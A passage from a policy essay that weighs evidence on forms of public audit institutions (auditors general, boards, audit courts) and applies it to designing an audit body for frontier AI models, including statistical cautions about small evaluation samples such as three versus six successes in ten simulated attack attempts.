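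An earlier version, Blume and Voigt's *Supreme Audit Institutions: Supremely Superfluous?* (2007), found that most of the estimated effects were far from statistically significant. It used data from an INTOSAI survey of the early 1990s and a 2003 OECD and World Bank survey of budget procedures, which covered different sets of countries. Blume and Voigt conceded that the number of countries looks low, but argued that adding more would probably not change the results.

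That argument is only partly convincing, because a small study can miss a real effect. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. If the true correlation between an auditor's form and some outcome were 0.3, a simple comparison of 40 countries would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. For an 80% chance, the correlation would have to be about 0.43. The study is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

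Kontogeorga and Papapanagiotou (2022), in *Auditing ethics and corruption*, compared corruption in OECD countries between 2015 and 2019, sorting the countries' auditors into an "Anglo-Saxon" group and a group of French-style courts. They used several indexes because researchers disagree on how to define corruption, and the Anglo-Saxon group did significantly better on all of them. They still concluded that no single model is necessarily the best for fighting corruption everywhere.

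The study has only two groups, so it can't show whether boards do better than single heads. Using several indexes also adds less confirmation than it seems to, because corruption indexes often draw on overlapping surveys of experts and businesspeople. The study also measures trust, but in government rather than in the auditor. An auditor who does excellent work by exposing a scandal may lower trust in government.

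Other researchers have studied how well auditors work rather than which form they take. Gustavson and Sundström (2018), in *Organizing the Audit Society*, surveyed experts on more than 100 countries. They defined good auditing as independent, professional and done on behalf of the people, and found that countries with good auditing had less corruption. An earlier paper, *Does Good Auditing Generate Quality of Government?*, applied the same definition to 122 countries and linked good auditing to better public-sector performance. Nonki Tadida (2023), in *Public auditing*, studied 117 countries and found lower perceived corruption where the auditor was independent and accountable, had a good mandate and had working relationships with other institutions.

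These results seem to contradict Blume and Voigt, who found no clear effect of independence. This may be because formal rules matter less than what happens in practice, which the experts were better placed to judge. But experts who consider a country clean may also assume that its auditors are good. And an honest government has less reason to interfere with its auditor, so low corruption could cause independent auditing as well as result from it.

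Literature reviews disagree about audit courts. *Public sector audit* (2019) describes the court system as "little effective" and the Anglo-American and Nordic institutions as relatively effective, but notes that little research covers Africa, Asia and Latin America. U4's *The role of supreme audit institutions in fighting corruption*, a review from a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre, cites two studies that link courts with more corruption. It also cites a 78-country study that found strong auditors reduced corruption, especially if they had greater powers to punish.

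Both results could be right. A power to impose fines may reduce corruption, while something else about the countries with audit courts makes it worse. If so, a government could give that power to an office with a single head, as South Africa has done.

The research also has large gaps. *Supreme Audit Institutions and their Contribution to Economic Development* (Mustapha, 2026) reviewed 105 articles published between 2015 and 2025, mostly by reading their abstracts. Only 36% used quantitative methods. Europe accounted for 53 articles and North America for two, so the United States, where most frontier developers are based, hardly features.

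### Why countries with audit courts may look more corrupt

A country's legal tradition affects which form of auditor it chooses, as UNODC notes. Lima and Crisóstomo's *Cultural factors, quality of government and the effectiveness of Supreme Audit Institutions* describes how this happened in Africa. France imposed its legal code on its colonies, Britain spread the common law, and after independence most countries kept the system they knew. Audit courts are common where French or Portuguese is an official language, and auditors general are common in former British colonies. The same history also shaped parliaments, police forces and ordinary courts, all of which affect corruption.

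History alone could produce the result. Suppose that 20 countries inherited strong institutions and score 70 out of 100 for clean government, while 20 others inherited weak ones and score 50. The form of the auditor doesn't affect any score. But 16 of the strong countries have auditors general and four have courts, and in the weak countries the numbers are reversed. The countries with auditors general then average (16 × 70 + 4 × 50) ÷ 20 = 66, and those with courts average 54. A researcher who ignored history would wrongly attribute the 12-point difference to the form of the auditor.

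Researchers usually control for legal tradition by comparing countries that share one. Hardly any common-law countries have an audit court, so the comparison has to be among civil-law countries, such as France and Italy, which have audit courts, and Germany and the Netherlands, which have audit boards. There are few such countries, and they differ in many other ways.

Lima and Crisóstomo rated auditors in 45 sub-Saharan African countries on independence, enforcement, timeliness and credibility. Ratings were higher in countries with a British colonial past, a Westminster-style auditor or better government overall. Since former British colonies usually have Westminster-style auditors, it is hard to tell which of the two matters. In many French-speaking countries, such as Mali and Togo, a state inspectorate reporting to the president or prime minister also audits the government, so a rating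 of the audit court covers only part of the system.

IDI's *Institutional Capacities* suggests another reason why researchers struggle to isolate one cause. An auditor's legal position, organisation and staff skills all affect one another, so perhaps no single outside factor has a measurable effect of its own.

Perceived corruption is also a poor measure of what auditors achieve. An audit court that fines officials in public may convince people that corruption is spreading, while a timid auditor who finds nothing does not. Conviction counts have a similar flaw, because they rise when prosecutors work harder.

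Studies within a single country avoid some of these problems. U4 describes one by the economists Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, who evaluated a Brazilian programme that audited local governments. The programme chose municipalities by public lottery, so those with and without an audit were similar to begin with. Audits reduced later corruption by about 8%. This is good evidence that audits can work, though the study doesn't compare different forms of audit body.

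*Can Politicians Police Themselves?* reports that in Brazil's audit courts, auditors whom elected officials had appointed with few constraints punished lawbreaking politicians less often than officials insulated from politics did, particularly when the politician belonged to the auditor's own party. Strict professional requirements for appointments did not remove the bias. All these auditors worked in courts, so the form of the institution can't explain the difference. This gives a government designing an AI audit body a better reason to worry about who appoints the auditors than any of the cross-country comparisons give it to avoid a court.

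### What the law gives each form

If one form came with much stronger legal protection than another, a government might still have a reason to prefer it. *Audit quality attributes of European Union supreme audit institutions*, by Clark, De Martinis and Krambia-Kapardis, examines such differences between 14 auditors general and 12 "courts of auditors", a group that includes boards such as the European Court of Auditors as well as true courts. It compares them on 30 points, using the laws of 25 EU countries and the rules of the European Court of Auditors as they stood in March 2003.

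| What the law provided | Auditors general (14) | Courts of auditors (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence is written into law | 10 | 10 |
| Wide powers to gather information | 13 | 11 |
| Freedom to choose what to audit | 6 | 5 |
| Reports go directly to parliament | 12 | 11 |
| The head can seek reappointment | 7 | 3 |
| An independent auditor checks the institution | 6 | 1 |

The two groups were much alike in independence and access. Fewer than half of the laws in each group expressly let the auditor choose what to audit, even though this freedom is one of INTOSAI's basic principles. A government that wants its AI auditor to have this freedom therefore has to write it into the law, whichever form it picks.

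The two groups differed more on reappointment, which half of the laws on auditors general allowed. Clark and colleagues argue that a fixed term without reappointment makes the head more independent. The groups also differed widely on who audits the audit institution. Only seven of the 26 laws provided for an independent auditor, and only two of those seven called for this auditor to examine the institution's performance as well as its accounts.

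These counts describe laws, and Clark and colleagues warn that practice may be better or worse. An institution can invite an outside auditor even if the law doesn't mention one. Many of the laws have also changed since 2003, including Britain's.

### Does evidence from public spending apply to AI?

A national auditor has only a distant influence on a country's deficit or productivity, because wars, elections and interest rates matter far more. Its form could make a real difference to the quality of its reports without visibly affecting such outcomes. An AI auditor's finding concerns one company and often one release, so a mistake could directly affect whether a dangerous model reaches the public. How the body decides may therefore matter more than it does in public finance.

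An advantage in auditing public finance might also not carry over to auditing AI. Lima and Crisóstomo cite the view that countries with audit courts have more corruption because their legislatures play a smaller part in holding government to account. If so, the auditor general's apparent advantage depends on a parliamentary committee that can call ministries back to explain themselves, and AI developers are much less answerable to such a committee. Corruption scores change little from year to year, so they would hardly reflect a court's slowness, but that slowness would matter a great deal two weeks before an AI system's release.

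Nobody can repeat these comparisons for AI, since only four public bodies come close to auditing frontier models and none is a board or a court. Experiments on particular arrangements are more useful for now. The Gujarat trial of assigned auditors and the laboratory tests of group decisions used random assignment or controlled conditions, so different national histories can't explain their results.

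### What makes a finding believable?

People may trust an auditor for reasons that have little to do with any one report. OECD's *Reputation as a safeguard for SAI independence* groups the reasons related to government itself into competence (whether an institution can do its job well) and values. A good reputation is useful because few readers will check an audit, but it is hard to build where people distrust the state. OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* cites a 2024 survey in which 39% of citizens had high or moderately high trust in their government and 44% had little or none.

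Sceptical readers need evidence that they, or someone they trust, can examine. The auditors should at least publish the standard, the test conditions, the number of attempts and every result. They should also set the number of attempts and register it with someone outside the body before they start.

Leaving out results can mislead readers badly even if every published number is correct. Suppose a model completes an attack in 30% of attempts. It will succeed at most once in about 15% of batches of ten attempts. A company that privately ran five batches would have a 55% chance (roughly 1 − 0.85⁵) of getting at least one such batch, and could show the auditors only that one. The auditors could make the opposite mistake by testing only until they got an alarming result.

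Auditors also need to give reasons that connect a finding to the standard. Readers learn little from "The model helped with hacking" unless the auditors explain how much help the standard allows and why the test is a valid measure of that help. Recorded dissents and the company's reply are most useful when they are equally specific. If the company identifies the attempts in which a filter was off, another team can check the logs, but it cannot check a general complaint about unfair testing.

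Replication by outsiders provides stronger evidence than anything the auditors write about themselves. Repeating the same test can catch mistakes in how it was run, and using a different test may show that the original method was wrong. If the methods are too dangerous to publish, a team with security clearance could repeat the work in private and announce whether it got the same answer, but it would need to be free to say if it didn't.

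Someone should also review the auditor's work as a whole, including audits that found no problem. Audit bodies of any form can give or receive such a review. Britain's National Audit Office, which has a single head, published a peer review of France's audit court in 2021, for example. But outside checks on national auditors have not been routine. In 2010 U4 looked for evidence of external audits of these institutions and found very little. The law that sets up an AI audit body could require a published review every two or three years. At least some reviewers should come from outside the small community that tests frontier models, or they may share its blind spots.

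### Three successes in ten attempts

Britain's AISI reported that one model completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts and that a later version completed it in six of ten. These results don't support the claim that the model's hacking ability doubled.

Ten attempts are a small sample of what a model would do over hundreds. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For three successes in ten, the exact interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The model would have less than a 3% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten if its true rate were 7%, or three or fewer times if it were 65%.

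The table adds what the intervals would be if each version had the same success rate over 50 attempts.

| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45% to 74% |

The intervals for ten attempts overlap heavily, but that doesn't prove the two versions are equal, so it is better to compare them directly. Together, the versions had nine successes in 20 attempts. If those nine had fallen at random, one or the other version would have got at least six of them more than a third of the time. The later version may well be better, as the result suggests, but chance could easily explain the gap. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the auditors would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

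Whether ten attempts are enough depends on the standard. If a rule forbids any model that can complete the attack, one genuine success is enough to establish a breach. If the rule allows a success rate of up to 5%, three successes in ten are enough, because the whole interval lies above 5%. If the rule allows a rate of up to 50%, neither three nor six successes in ten are enough to tell whether the model breaches it, even though six in ten is above the limit.

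A result with no successes needs even more caution, because a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, the auditors would need about 300 attempts without a success. The number of attempts matters because companies will want to present a short run of failures as proof of safety.

The intervals also cover only random variation between attempts, and they assume that the attempts were independent and that conditions stayed the same. They don't account for a network that was easier than a real one, poor instructions to the model or too little computing time. In the disputed release, the company complains that the test networks were unrealistic. A thousand more attempts on the same networks would give a very precise estimate for those networks, but it might not apply to real ones.

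An honest finding on the AISI figures could read as follows:

> Under the conditions listed here, the earlier version completed this simulated attack in three of ten attempts and the later version in six of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the later version is better or to estimate either success rate closely. The test does not measure how often either version would succeed against a real, defended network.

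A regulator can learn from this result that both versions can carry out the attack, which may be all it needs to ask for better safeguards. Many readers will find the result less satisfying than a headline about doubled ability.

Changing the form of an audit body doesn't increase what it can learn from ten attempts. Suppose the rule forbids a success rate above 50% and the later version's true rate is 60%. In ten attempts, the model will still succeed five times or fewer about 37% of the time. A single head who goes by the count will then wrongly clear it, and so will a board of five, unanimously, because all its members rely on the same misleading result. An audit court would let both sides question the experts, so the judges might learn that ten attempts are too few to settle the case, but they still wouldn't learn the true rate from the hearing.

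With 50 attempts, the chance of wrongly clearing the model falls to about 10%. A head, a board or a judge could order the extra attempts, provided the body can pay for the computing time and the developer can't withdraw the model before the tests finish.
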